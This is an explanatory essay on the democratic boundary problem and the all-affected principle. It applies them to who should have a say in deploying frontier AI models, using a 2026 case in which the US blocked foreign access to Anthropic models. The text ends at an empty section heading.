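# The all-affected principle and who should have a voice in decisions to deploy powerful technologies

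## Why is it hard to say who should decide about a powerful technology?

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in making it. It is one of several answers to the question of who "the people" are in a democracy. Democratic theorists long said little about this question. Song (2012) observes in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that most of them assumed the people were the nation, or whoever lives within an existing state's borders. That assumption works tolerably well for decisions about a school curriculum, but less well for a technology that one organisation builds in one country and people all over the world use, depend on or suffer from.

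A case from 2026 shows the difficulty. On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the end of that week, the US Department of Commerce had blocked foreign access to them after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic complied by taking both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July (The News International, *Fable 5 returns*, 2026). A week later, Anthropic itself chose to restrict access by removing the model from ordinary subscriptions and charging customers by use (Mehta, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, 2026).

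On the Monday before the model's release, whose approval would have made releasing it democratic? Anthropic's employees and shareholders had a stake in the decision. So did American citizens, whose laws the company must obey, and future users in every other country. People who would never use the model had a stake too, because it was widely said to be capable of cyberattacks, which might target anyone's hospital or bank. A reasonable person could argue for any of these groups. A vote, the obvious democratic way to choose between them, cannot settle the matter because someone would first have to decide who could vote.

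### What it means to have a say

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Deployment means making a technology available for use outside the organisation that built it, so selling access to Fable 5 was deployment but testing it internally was not. The demos (from the Greek for "the people") is the group of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision.

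Voice is any recognised way of influencing a decision, and some forms are much stronger than others. A person who is heard can speak at a meeting or comment in a consultation, but those in charge may then do as they like. A person with representation has someone else, such as a member of parliament or a trade union, to speak, bargain or vote on their behalf. A voter has a share in the decision itself, and a person with a veto can block it alone. In June the Commerce Department in effect vetoed foreign access to the two models, while a user in Nairobi or Lyon could at most complain.

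Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, define influence broadly. They include protest marches, newspaper opinion pieces, and a passive kind of influence, in which the law obliges decision makers to review how their choices will affect other people. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, a 2004 draft, suggests a stricter starting point. When a group must choose between options A and B, a member has some influence if there is at least one possible pattern of preferences among the others in which the group will choose A if and only if that member prefers A to B. A comment that officials would ignore in every possible situation fails this test, but a single vote among a hundred million passes it under majority rule, because the others might split evenly.

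It is doubtful that passive influence, where decision makers only consider people's interests, gives those people a voice. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) separates who should make a decision from how they should make it, and treats the duty to weigh other people's interests mainly as part of the "how". For example, a company could carefully study the interests of a billion people before it deploys a model and still give none of them a voice in the decision.

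### Why a vote cannot choose the voters

The British lawyer Ivor Jennings described this difficulty in 1956, when he criticized President Woodrow Wilson's doctrine of self-determination, the idea that after the First World War peoples should govern themselves. He called it ridiculous because "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people". Anthony Whelan opens *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* (1994) with this passage and sets out to defend Wilson against it, but he concedes that Wilson's principle contained no test for deciding who the people are.

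The peace settlement supports his point. In Schleswig, on the Danish-German border, the inhabitants voted in several small units, and the new frontier followed the results. Danes and Germans both counted as peoples there. The Czechs, by contrast, received a state that included many border areas where Germans were the majority, and those Germans counted as a minority, with much weaker rights than a people had. In each place, somebody had chosen the unit beforehand, and that choice determined much of the outcome.

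In 1983 the American political scientist Frederick Whelan turned the point into a general challenge to democratic theory and named it the boundary problem, as it is still known. The problem is how to decide who belongs to the demos, the people who govern in a democracy, when a demos seems to be required to make that choice.

1. A democratic decision needs a rule that says who may vote.
2. The choice of that rule is itself a collective decision, and a weighty one, so by democratic standards the people should make it by a vote.
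3. That earlier vote also needs a rule that says who may take part.
4. The choice of the earlier rule calls for a vote earlier still, and so on without end.

If every group of voters must be chosen by an earlier vote, either the chain of votes never stops and nobody gets to vote on anything, or it stops at a group of voters that no vote has authorised.

This regress would arise in deciding whether to release an AI model. If one person proposes a worldwide referendum and another says only American voters should decide, they could hold a preliminary vote on who should take part in the main one. But whether the organisers open the preliminary vote only to Americans or to the whole world, they have already taken a side. Adding an earlier round would raise the same problem. Each electorate would also probably tend to confirm its own right to decide.

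Real disputes can also be about who should have a vote. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* discusses the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland, which went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the citizens of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded either as a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, and counting the ballots more carefully would not have settled their disagreement. The paper also discusses Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges for drivers. Only city residents could vote, and many people objected that commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too.

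One simple solution is to let every society define its own people however it likes. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held this view, arguing that if a society excludes some people on grounds of sex, religion or race, outsiders may disapprove but have no basis for calling it undemocratic. The political scientist Robert Dahl answered, as Song recounts, that on this view Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and that the American South was plainly undemocratic towards the black citizens it excluded. Dahl's reply is hard to reject, and it suggests that people do have standards for judging a demos, whatever the regress may show about votes.

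Frederick Whelan held that the problem was "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory" and hoped that admitting this would moderate the claims people make in democracy's name. Song replies that the circle is vicious only for someone who thinks of democracy purely as a procedure. Those who value democracy for a reason, such as the equal standing of persons, can ask which demos would best serve that reason without a prior vote. Arrhenius similarly distinguishes a normative ideal, a standard for judging arrangements, from a decision method, a practical rule for running them. An ideal of democracy might still provide a standard for comparing electorates, even though a voting method cannot determine its own electorate.

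These replies seem right but incomplete. The regress rules out a vote as the ultimate source of the demos, but some principle could still define it. A principle would only reduce the problem, however, because somebody has to apply it. If everyone affected by a model's release should have a say, some official, court or company must judge whom the release affects, and people will disagree about that judgement and about who was entitled to make it.

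### Keeping the old boundaries or leaving them open

People who think the regress has no solution tend to react in one of two ways, which Miller (2020) labels conservative and radical in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*. The conservative reaction is to stay with existing states, because their borders are accidents of history but any new ones would be arbitrary too. For frontier AI, this would leave the decision with the country where the company happens to be. Other countries would have a say only so far as they can control what crosses their own borders.

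Miller's worry about this is historical. People have redrawn boundaries in the past with good results for democracy, usually where the old ones held together populations that found it difficult to live as one people, and there is no reason to think such revision has come to an end. An argument from arbitrariness cannot explain why some of these changes were improvements. (Song also wants the state to bound the demos, but on the different ground that states secure political equality and solidarity.)

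The radical reaction is to treat every demos as provisional and open to challenge, above all from the people it leaves out. Foreigners heavily affected by a state's decisions could then claim a say in them. Miller worries that this would be unstable, because a democracy needs a fairly settled group of members to make coherent decisions over time. If the membership is always in dispute, the group may never decide anything. The problem is worse for AI because companies replace their leading models within months, so a dispute over who should vote on a model could easily continue after the model has been replaced.

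### What technology adds

The boundary problem isn't specific to technology, but a powerful technology removes some of the conditions that let people ignore it.

One reason is that a powerful technology's effects cross borders. Arrhenius imagines that the US government plans an atmospheric nuclear test and can hold it either over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would harm only Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout to Mexicans alone. The government holds a referendum, and Americans vote for the border. If the demos, the group entitled to decide, is the population of the state, then the border test is the more democratic choice, because Mexicans' views were never supposed to count. Few people will accept that, so the example gives us strong reason to doubt that existing borders alone can settle who should decide.

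The Mexicans in the fallout example can only lose, but foreigners are also customers of AI companies and may want the product badly. The June 2026 order affected them by taking a model away. So a decision to withhold a frontier model affects people abroad just as a decision to release it does, and whichever is the default, outsiders face the consequences of a choice they did not make.

Some effects of a technology also cannot be undone. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within days because customers reached it through the company's own services. Had the company published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, people everywhere could have kept copies, and no order from Washington could have recalled them all. This matters because democracies have usually been late to include people wrongly left out of the demos, the group entitled to take part in decisions. Parliaments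 made laws for women who had no vote, and once women won the vote, they could press for different laws. Late inclusion is a poor remedy when the harm is irreversible, and it offers least to people not yet born, whom Arrhenius lists among the groups that could take part only through proxies.

Irreversibility counts most against the radical response to the regress, because that response relies on excluded people being able to challenge a boundary after it has wronged them. If deployment can't be undone, the question of who decides needs some answer beforehand. This does not by itself show that the demos should be larger, because delay can also do lasting damage, for instance to patients who die before a useful drug arrives.

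Finally, the decision often starts with a private firm. Fung and Gray take an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This gives some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. Foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers, because they have no democratic way to object. AI companies raise a similar problem. In an interview that Fortune (2025) reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no one had elected him or Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, and that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies".

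Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, disputes the view that a firm needs no demos because it coerces nobody and an elected legislature can always bind it by law. He argues that an employer's power can threaten workers' freedom as much as a statute can. Whether the law is enough to protect people is a question of fact, and he thinks that globalisation, privatisation and the handing of public tasks to outside bodies have weakened states' control. The events of June are partial evidence against him, since a government stopped a leading AI company within days. But that government answered to American voters, and the foreigners whose access it cut off had no vote in its decision or the company's.

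A company's openness does not settle who should decide. Anthropic has published a constitution for its models, a long document on how they should behave and why. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits the document's reasoning but argues that transparency differs from democratic authorisation, and that no democratic body has the authority to determine such principles. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise argues that legitimacy is weak partly because private actors exercise public-facing authority that nobody has authorised.

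The boundary problem explains why the missing authorisation is hard to supply. A state already has an electorate, even if its borders are accidental. A frontier AI company has staff, investors and customers, and it affects many people who have never heard of it, but neither law nor custom makes any of these groups a demos. Anyone who tried to create one would have to settle which issues it may decide (its scope) and who is entitled to take part (its domain of participants, which Miller calls the constituency).

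## How does what is decided differ from who takes part?

Oxford City Council runs the city's rubbish collection but has no power over its health services. Miller uses this example to illustrate scope, the range of issues a body may decide, which people tend to overlook in disputes about the demos. The same residents elect the council and use both services, so no argument about who should have a vote could explain why the council controls only one of them. Miller doubts that this limit makes Oxford undemocratic, since a people can govern itself without one council deciding everything.

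In Miller's view, anyone drawing the boundaries of a democracy has to set three variables: the scope, or what is decided; the domain of participants, or who decides; and the range of application, or the places and people to which a decision applies. Miller calls the participants the "constituency" and uses "domain" for the range of application.

He seems to have used "domain" differently before. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) summarise his 2009 article "Democracy's Domain" as a comparison of two ways to delimit the demos. Liberals, who value democracy mainly for its results, tend to include everyone with interests at stake. Radicals, who value it mainly for its own sake, look for people who trust and identify with one another. Both views are about who takes part, so "domain" in that title is probably closer to what he later called the constituency.

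Scope gets the least attention of the three. Miller suggests this is because theorists usually have states in mind and assume that a sovereign state may decide anything within its own territory. Once they also consider cities, regions and international bodies, someone has to decide which of them handles which issue. *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), a chapter in the volume that Fung and Gray edited, calls the three variables jurisdiction, territory and membership. It argues for settling them together because a judgement about one usually rests on assumptions about the others. For example, whether a state may turn a foreigner away at the border depends partly on whether it was right to deny that person membership, and partly on whether it helped to cause the conditions that made them want to move.

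In Miller's ideal case, a group of people makes decisions that apply only where they live, on issues that are properly theirs. When a case departs from this ideal, a reformer can change who decides, where the decisions apply or which issues they cover. Some states, for instance, make terrorism or drug trafficking a crime anywhere in the world, which in theory subjects billions of foreigners to laws they had no part in making. One remedy would be to give those foreigners a vote. Miller would rather have states stop legislating so widely and make reciprocal arrangements to deal with crime across borders.

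### A nuclear plant near the border

A nuclear power station near a border is a common example in this literature, and Miller takes it from Arrhenius. Sweden's Barsebäck plant was a real case. It stood across a narrow strait from Copenhagen, and *To trust or not to trust?* (Meyer, 2022) describes the tension it caused between Sweden and Denmark until it closed, in stages, in 1999 and 2005. In October 2025, local politicians in the Swedish town of Kävlinge were looking into a new plant on the site, about 23 kilometres from Copenhagen, according to doi.dk's *Swedish politicians consider possible new nuclear power plant in Barsebäck* (2025).

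Suppose a town like this could approve a nuclear plant by itself. Its scope includes power stations, the townspeople are the domain of participants, and the permit applies to a plot of land inside the town. These three match, but an accident could still send radiation across the water. Because the permit legally applies only on the town's own soil, Miller's scheme can be used to identify a mismatch only if the range of application also includes the places where a decision's serious effects fall. Miller does not say this explicitly, but his approach needs it to cover technology at all, since most of what people fear from technology is harm that no law ordered.

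One repair is to give the neighbours a vote, but how much this would help them depends on who else is voting. Suppose the town has 20,000 voters, the foreign city across the strait has a million, and the country that wants the plant has seven million. If the city joins a town referendum, it casts 98 percent of the votes and the town loses control of its own land. If it joins a national referendum, it casts one vote in eight and may lose heavily. Miller warns against assuming that people who gain a vote will get a better result. The existing majority may vote as before, or even harden its position when newcomers challenge it. We therefore need some theory of how the enlarged electorate would behave to judge whether giving the neighbours a vote is a real remedy.

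Another option is to keep the same electorate and limit where the effects fall. The country could build the plant far inland, or choose a design that cannot spread radiation beyond the site. In *Defining the demos*, Saunders (2012) defends the general idea that any group may run its own affairs for mutual benefit but should not impose burdens on outsiders, much as individuals may act freely but not injure other people. Moving the plant inland shifts the danger to people who can vote on it, but doesn't remove it. List and Koenig-Archibugi call such measures "externality-limiting strategies" (an externality is an effect on people outside the decision) and point out that these effects are often hard to contain.

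The remaining option is to transfer the issue from the town to another body, perhaps a joint commission of the two countries with power over nuclear sites near their border. In practice this overlaps with admitting the neighbours to the decision, but it gives them a say over reactors without giving them one over the town's schools. Miller similarly argues that fishermen plainly ought to have a voice in allocating fishing quotas, but that this does not settle whether a local, national or regional body should allocate them.

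### Who decides, how they decide and what they decide

Even the right people may decide badly. *Who Should Decide?* covers what the right decision is, as well as who should make it and how. In Valentini's simplest case, a man called Marc wants to give money to charity. Marc should choose the charity, because the money is his. He should base his choice on how important each charity's goals are and how effectively it pursues them. Several charities would be good choices, but a corrupt one would not.

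The reasons for giving someone the decision vary from case to case. Marc's claim rests on his autonomy and on the idea that donations should be voluntary. A lecturer sets the exam for a course mainly because this tends to produce fair, well-designed exams, and the lecturer's autonomy matters little. Valentini finds several arrangements plausible for appointing a new colleague to a university department, including a vote of the whole department and a small committee with outside experts. The wider vote gives more people a sense that the appointment is theirs, but it may end in deadlock if the department is divided. She concludes that who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice and on local circumstances, and that no single principle settles every case.

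Valentini's "what" is easily confused with Miller's scope. Scope is about which questions a body may take up, and Valentini's "what" is about the right answer to one of them. If Oxford City Council adopted a foolish timetable for rubbish collection, it would have the wrong answer, but rubbish collection would still be within its scope.

In the case of the border plant, her distinction separates complaints that call for different remedies. People across the strait might say that the town should not have decided alone, that the council never considered how their city would evacuate, or that the reactor is unsafe. A joint commission would answer the complaint about who decided. It might still neglect the evacuation or approve the same unsafe reactor, since the right people following a sound process can reach a wrong decision.

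### One release, several decisions

Releasing an AI model usually involves several decisions: to train the model, to offer it as a service, perhaps to publish its weights, and to set rules for its use. A company can handle each differently. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes public processes that start from a "remit" (the question to settle) and a "constituent population" (the people from whom participants are drawn). These correspond roughly to scope and the domain of participants. In the paper's example, a company lets a public process write its decision on whether to release a new model, but keeps the power to amend or veto it on terms fixed in advance. For the rules on how the model should behave, the same company commits to hold a public process whenever certain conditions arise, and to obey the result.

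Training a model affects the people whose writing, pictures and code are used, those who live beside the data centres, and the company's own staff. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that the public should have a part in AI partly because it produces the data, and that citizens should be able to deliberate on how developers use that data. A model that nobody outside the company can use has few other effects yet, but it carries a risk for everyone else, because somebody might steal it and because a company that has paid for an expensive model will want to sell it.

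Offering the model as a service extends its effects to customers and everyone they use it on. *The Right to AI* mentions access to loans and university admissions. Someone denied a loan may never have opened an account with the AI company or agreed to its terms. The company can still adjust where its decision applies by choosing which countries it sells in. The US government's order of June 2026, for example, was meant to narrow where Anthropic's decision to deploy applied, but it did not widen the group that made the decision.

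Publishing the weights removes that control, because nobody can recall the copies. It also, in effect, limits what other bodies can decide, though they had no part in the choice to publish. Someone who runs a copy can retrain it to remove the developer's restrictions, so a parliament or citizens' assembly that later wanted to set rules for the model would have few ways left to enforce them.

This helps explain why supporters and opponents of publishing weights can both appeal to democracy. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) finds that people use the word for at least four goals, which sometimes conflict: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and wider control over how it is governed. Publishing weights serves the first two goals very well. But if the developer alone decides to publish them, the public has no control over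 that decision and less control over what follows.

The rules of use affect users most directly, but different rules also matter to different groups. A rule about political persuasion matters most to voters in a country with an upcoming election, and very little to a programmer who wants help with a spreadsheet. A rule about medical advice matters to patients. The technique for building rules into a model does not settle who should write them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates the technical problem of making an AI system obey constraints from the normative problem of choosing the constraints. In constitutional AI, for instance, a developer trains a model to follow a written list of principles. The training would work the same way whether the list came from experts in ethics or from everyone the system affects.

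So a single electorate for "the release" would be a poor fit for most of these decisions. Residents beside a data centre have a strong claim over its water use and noise, and a much weaker one over what the model tells patients abroad. The reverse is true for people on other continents. But splitting the release into separate decisions also creates a problem, because the decisions depend on one another. If a company invited the public to write the rules of use but decided alone to publish the weights, the public's rules could have very little effect. Whoever divides up the decisions needs to ask which of them can undo the others.

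### Equality and solidarity as guides to the boundary

Separating the variables still leaves open how to set them. Like Song, Miller looks to the values of democracy for an answer, and he favours units whose members can treat one another as political equals and feel some solidarity.

Miller takes political equality to mean that members should, as far as possible, have an equal opportunity to influence what the group decides, which requires more than equal votes. This is hard to achieve in a single decision, because the majority usually gets its way and the minority gets nothing. Over a long series of decisions, each member can expect to succeed more often than not. If a hundred people make ten decisions, each by sixty votes to forty, and the sides change from one issue to the next, people will on average be on the winning side six times. If the same sixty people win every time, the average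 is still six, but the other forty never win.

For this reason Miller wants a stable membership to decide many different issues, with boundaries drawn around people whose interests overlap. He borrows the idea of a "common world" from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, meaning one in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's. In such a world, a permanent majority is unlikely to form. Miller counts cultural interests as well as material ones, so a state in which one group settles every cultural question in its own favour is not a common world. There may be a case for dividing such a state.

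He values solidarity for practical reasons. People who feel it will obey laws they dislike, trusting that others will do the same, so the state does not have to rely mainly on force. They will also look for decisions that everyone can tolerate. Theorists disagree about where the feeling comes from. Some think almost any group can develop it by working together over time, while others think it needs an existing shared identity, such as a common culture.

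This proposal is hard to apply to a technology with worldwide effects. A frontier model affects nearly everyone, but the world's people do not live in a common world in Christiano's sense. A farmer in Bolivia and an accountant in Osaka may both have a great deal at stake in the same model and very little else in common. It is also easy to imagine permanent majorities in a worldwide electorate, for example on how far the few countries with leading AI companies should share the profits. Song raises a further difficulty in her account of political inequality, where she observes that specialists and interest groups dominate complex policy because ordinary citizens often cannot work out where their own interests lie. Decisions about releasing AI models are especially hard for citizens to follow.

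List and Koenig-Archibugi are more hopeful about a global demos. They think theorists have worried too much about who belongs to a demos and too little about what it must be able to do. They count a collection of people as a demos if it can organise itself democratically in a way that lets it act much as a state does, and they argue that deliberation across borders might help the world's population become such a group. Their argument shows that present divisions need not be permanent, but it is less useful for decisions that must be made soon.

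Miller's answer for problems that cross borders is more modest. He thinks rules can be legitimate without being made democratically, and accepts that states may create valuable international regulation by negotiating with one another, even though no electorate controls it directly. States might, for example, agree to ban publishing the weights of models above a certain level of danger. This seems the most practical part of his view, but List and Koenig-Archibugi point out that international agreements often come from bargaining in which power and resources count for more than any process that people generally regard as legitimate. The two or three states with leading AI companies would have most of the power in such a negotiation, and the citizens of a dictatorship would have nobody there to represent them.

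Miller's standard also applies differently to the separate decisions in a release. Rules of use are revised repeatedly, so people who lose one argument may win the next, and a standing body with a settled membership could give them something like equal influence over time. But a powerful model's weights are published only once, so those who lose that vote cannot expect a later one to make up for it. Miller's reason for accepting defeat in a single decision, that other decisions will follow, is much weaker here.

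When a company keeps a model's weights and sells access country by country, each state can decide whether its own people may use the model. This may be as close as a frontier model can come to Miller's ideal, but it still falls well short, because a customer in one country can use the model to attack a hospital in another, even if the second country's government has refused to allow the model.

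## What does the all-affected principle say, and does being affected justify a right to take part?

A foreign company made a decision that could seriously harm that hospital's patients, and their own government opposed it. Under the all-affected principle, the patients should have had a say in the decision.

The idea appears in the sixth-century law code of the Roman emperor Justinian as the maxim *quod omnes similiter tangit, ab omnibus comprobetur*, which Fung and Gray translate as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, notes that the maxim belonged to private law and that the idea has moved into democratic theory only over the last several decades. The maxim was also stricter than the modern principle, because requiring approval from everyone a decision touches gives each of them a veto, whereas someone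 with a say in the modern sense can be outvoted.

### Three versions of the principle

Many people trace the modern use of the principle to Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that "everyone who is affected by the decisions of a government" is entitled to a part in governing. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately raised doubts about it. He asked whether city residents who are affected differently by decisions about schools and zoning should vote on one issue but not the other, and whether people who pay more tax should have a greater voice. A friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people ought to vote in US elections because American politics affected them so much. Dahl warned against laughing this off. As Fung recounts, he thought the real absurdity was that no system of government effectively represented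 the interest the two peoples shared.

Miller quotes a more abstract version from Arrhenius, in which people "relevantly affected by a decision" ought to have influence over it "in some sense". Fung is more specific, holding that an individual should be able to influence an organisation if and only if it makes decisions that regularly or deeply affect that individual's important interests.

These versions give different results for the release of Fable 5. Dahl's version applies to governments, so it would give foreigners a claim on the US government, which cut off their access, but none on Anthropic. Arrhenius's version covers the release itself, though the words "relevantly" and "in some sense" leave open who has a claim and what they may claim. Fung's version gives people a standing claim to influence the company rather than any one decision. A programmer whose living depends on Anthropic's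 models would have such a claim, as would someone badly harmed by a single release, but a person who tried the model once out of curiosity would not.

Even these versions leave open what counts as a say. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz insists on a vote or some other direct influence, because a benevolent monarch might consider his subjects' interests and let them plead their case while keeping all the power himself. The principle can also be used for different purposes. Fung and Gray describe a modest use, as a tripwire that alerts us to a possible democratic failure, and a more demanding one, as a yardstick for designing institutions. The most ambitious use is as the foundation that justifies democracy. Most of the objections below are aimed at this last use, and a principle that failed as a foundation might still make a good tripwire.

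### Why being affected might give someone a claim

Supporters usually appeal to examples, such as the laws that parliaments made for women who had no vote, or a reactor near a border. Miller agrees that such cases are troubling but denies that they establish the principle, because they are also wrong under other principles. The women, for instance, had to obey the laws as well as live with their effects. Supporters still need to explain why being affected should give anyone a right to take part.

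Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, went looking for that reason. They found three candidates in the literature (interest protection, self-government and welfare), added two of their own (equal relations and fairness), and rejected all five. Several of the arguments share a form:

1. If a decision affects a person's interests, she has a certain good if and only if she takes part in making the decision.
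2. She is entitled to that good.
3. So she is entitled to take part.

The opening premise is very demanding because "if and only if" means that taking part always provides the good and that nothing else does.

In the argument from interest protection, the good that a say provides is an opportunity to protect one's own interests. This is probably the most natural way to understand the principle. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* (Bengtson 2021) reports Frederick Whelan's view that people put the principle forward in a "spirit of defensiveness", to protect themselves against costs that others would impose on them. But voting doesn't always protect people, and other arrangements sometimes protect them better. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. Suppose the two countries set up a joint democratic body to regulate the smoke. If nearly all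 of the 30 million Peruvians want to keep the factories running, they will outvote the 10 million Bolivians. The Bolivians might do better under an international commission that had to hear them and allowed appeals, even if it gave them no direct influence over its decisions. A defender can rightly answer that the argument promises only an opportunity, not success, but that opportunity gives little protection to people who are outvoted every time.

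The welfare argument says that whenever a decision affects someone, total well-being is greatest if and only if that person takes part, and that we should make total well-being as great as possible. A single counter-example defeats this argument, and there are many. A weaker claim, that including people usually makes things go better overall, is believable, and Miller thinks people rely on something like it whenever they defend the all-affected principle by its results. But that gives us only a rule of thumb, so anyone who could show that including a certain group would make matters worse would have a reason to reject that group's claim to take part.

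The argument from self-government says that a person affected by a decision is entitled to govern herself, and that she does so if and only if she takes part in the decision. Bengtson gives the case against this argument in his 2020 dissertation, *Who Should Decide?* Some people vote with no intention of accepting the result if they lose. If self-government requires some control over one's life, then any control these people have does not come from their vote.

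Bengtson also uses the philosopher Daniel Viehoff's argument that extending a democracy's authority can leave people with less control over their own lives. Suppose a hundred people each choose their own working hours, then agree to set everyone's hours by vote. Each person gains a hundredth of the control over the other ninety-nine people's hours but keeps only a hundredth of the control over their own.

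This is persuasive about turning a private matter into a collective one, but less so about a decision that people already don't control. The hospital's patients had no control over the company's release, so a small share in that decision would take nothing away from them. It would also give them very little, since one vote among millions hardly amounts to governing oneself. A defender might say instead that the people as a whole govern themselves. Bengtson replies that a large group would still control its affairs if it left out any one member, so collective self-government cannot explain why that particular person must have a vote. The defender could answer that it would be arbitrary to leave out one person and admit everyone else. That is a good answer, but it rests on fairness or equality rather than self-government.

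The argument that fairness requires including everyone affected by a decision faces a dilemma. Bengtson's dissertation raises it as an objection to giving a vote to everyone whom a decision binds, but it applies equally well to everyone whom a decision affects. If fairness is comparative, it depends on how people are treated relative to others with the same claim, so a body could treat all the affected people fairly by including none of them. If fairness is absolute, each person ought to be included regardless of what happens to the rest, but then the argument assumes that affected people have a right to take part, which is what it was meant to show.

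The last candidate is that democracy is part of relating to one another as equals. Bengtson explores this as a better basis for deciding who belongs to the demos, but it gives a different demos from the all-affected principle. On this view, people belong if they stand in the right kind of social relation, and a decision can affect people who have no such relation with its makers. He concludes, for example, that people not yet born should have no part in choosing today's climate policy. Miklosi (2012) also focuses on equality, arguing in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* that when it seems wrong for people to be affected by a decision they had no part in, inequality fully explains the wrong, without any appeal to their exclusion.

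Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen conclude that we should suspend belief in the all-affected principle, look for a reason for it that nobody has yet identified, or both. They argue by elimination, which can hardly establish more. Their standard is also demanding, since it requires a reason why each affected individual must have a vote. Bengtson finds that the all-subjected principle, on which everyone bound or coerced by a decision should have a say, cannot meet it either. Many voting rights that nobody doubts would probably fail it too, because one citizen's vote in a national election almost never protects that citizen's interests. The standard may be too high, or the right to vote may always rest on people's standing as equals. The second possibility would count against the all-affected principle, because the effects of a decision would then at most indicate where to look for inequality.

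Warren comes closest to a published reply. He concedes that those who use the principle have mostly not given a fully adequate answer to the charge that being affected does not in itself justify a claim. His own answer begins by limiting the interests that count to two. Self-development is the growth of the capabilities people need to realise their potential. Self-determination, as he understands it, is the opportunity to govern oneself together with others and to help set the conditions for doing so. He argues that everyone has an equal moral claim to both, and that where people depend on one another for them, each should therefore have influence over the terms.

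On Warren's view, taking part is a component of self-determination, so even a wise regulator could not supply that good without it. But he still has to explain why people are entitled to determine their lives jointly with everyone whose choices affect them, and not just with their fellow citizens. He answers that even capable states no longer control all the effects that matter for their citizens' self-government. This is clearly true of AI, as the hospital case shows. It is less clear that this lack of control gives the patients a claim to take part in the company's decisions. It might only give their government a reason to seek a treaty.

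### Suitors, job candidates and bidders

The best-known counter-example comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will deeply affect all four, along with anyone else who hopes to marry one of them. Nobody would suggest that she and the four men should vote on whom she marries.

Fung takes this to show only that the usual wording of the principle is too loose. His own version applies to organisations, and a woman choosing a husband isn't one. Warren replies that the point of democracy is self-government among people of equal moral worth, so it could never justify letting some people impose such a choice on another. Stilz finds Warren's focus on self-development inadequate, because marrying the person he loves surely matters to a suitor's self-development too. In her view, he has no say simply because the choice lies within the woman's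 rights.

Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, accepts that the choice is the woman's but thinks the example hides how large a say other people already had in her marriage, by settling which options she could choose from. When Nozick was writing in the early 1970s, the law did not allow her to marry another woman, and remaining single brought legal and social penalties. Someone can have an undisputed right to decide and still face a poor set of choices. The same concern applies when anyone offers the public a vote on a new technology, because whoever writes the question also decides which answers are possible.

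Limiting the principle to organisations still leaves difficulties. Miller gives two cases of high-stakes decisions by organisations. Job candidates have more at stake than anyone else in a selection committee's decision, but we don't invite them to join the committee. When firms bid for a government contract, their employees may gain or lose a great deal of money, but we don't let them help choose the winner. Stilz adds that Harvard turned away 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its current students and faculty combined. If all those applicants had been able to vote on admissions, they would probably have admitted themselves, and Harvard would have found it very hard to go on teaching.

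A common reply is that the principle applies to all decisions except those protected by individual or group rights. The woman has a right to choose whom she marries and a university has a right to choose its staff, so outsiders have no claim to a say in those choices.

Stilz doubts that much remains. If a university can have a right to make decisions that affect outsiders, she sees no reason why a political community can't have one. Suppose the Navajo Nation, a self-governing Native American people, has to choose whether its elementary schools will teach in Navajo or only in English. The choice affects people who sell English textbooks and people who hope to teach English there, but she thinks the decision belongs to the Navajo Nation alone. If she is right, an account of rights is enough to settle who may take part, without the all-affected principle.

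Defenders of the all-affected principle can ask who decides which rights a group has. Some theorists, including Arash Abizadeh, think that the self-determination of separate peoples should derive from that of a global demos, so the principle would still determine who takes part at the highest level. Stilz answers that if a world majority forcibly merged the Navajo Nation into a larger unit, the Nation's members would have no reason to obey. Some rights must therefore limit even a demos that includes everyone.

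The appeal to rights explains well why the suitors have no say, because the woman's freedom is what matters there. It fits the government contract less well, since a government spending public money isn't exercising a freedom of its own. The bidders have no say because the choice must be impartial, and that reason would be just as good if nobody's autonomy were involved.

The principle may still have a role alongside rights, however. Miller, who is generally a critic of it, describes a case where it seems to be needed. The residents' association in his neighbourhood decides to plant trees and repaint buildings. It makes no laws and coerces nobody, but he thinks that as a resident he should surely be allowed to take part and give his views, and the best explanation is that the campaign affects him. No one has a prior right to exclude him, and his involvement would not make an impartial decision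 less impartial. Under those conditions the principle looks sound.

Whether a frontier AI release meets those conditions depends on whether it lies within the company's rights. If releasing a model is like Harvard admitting students, outsiders have no claim to take part in the decision, however much it affects them. But Stilz holds that duties of justice limit all such rights, and a company whose product could be used to attack hospitals would have trouble showing that the decision is its own business in the same way.

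### Considering people's interests and letting them decide

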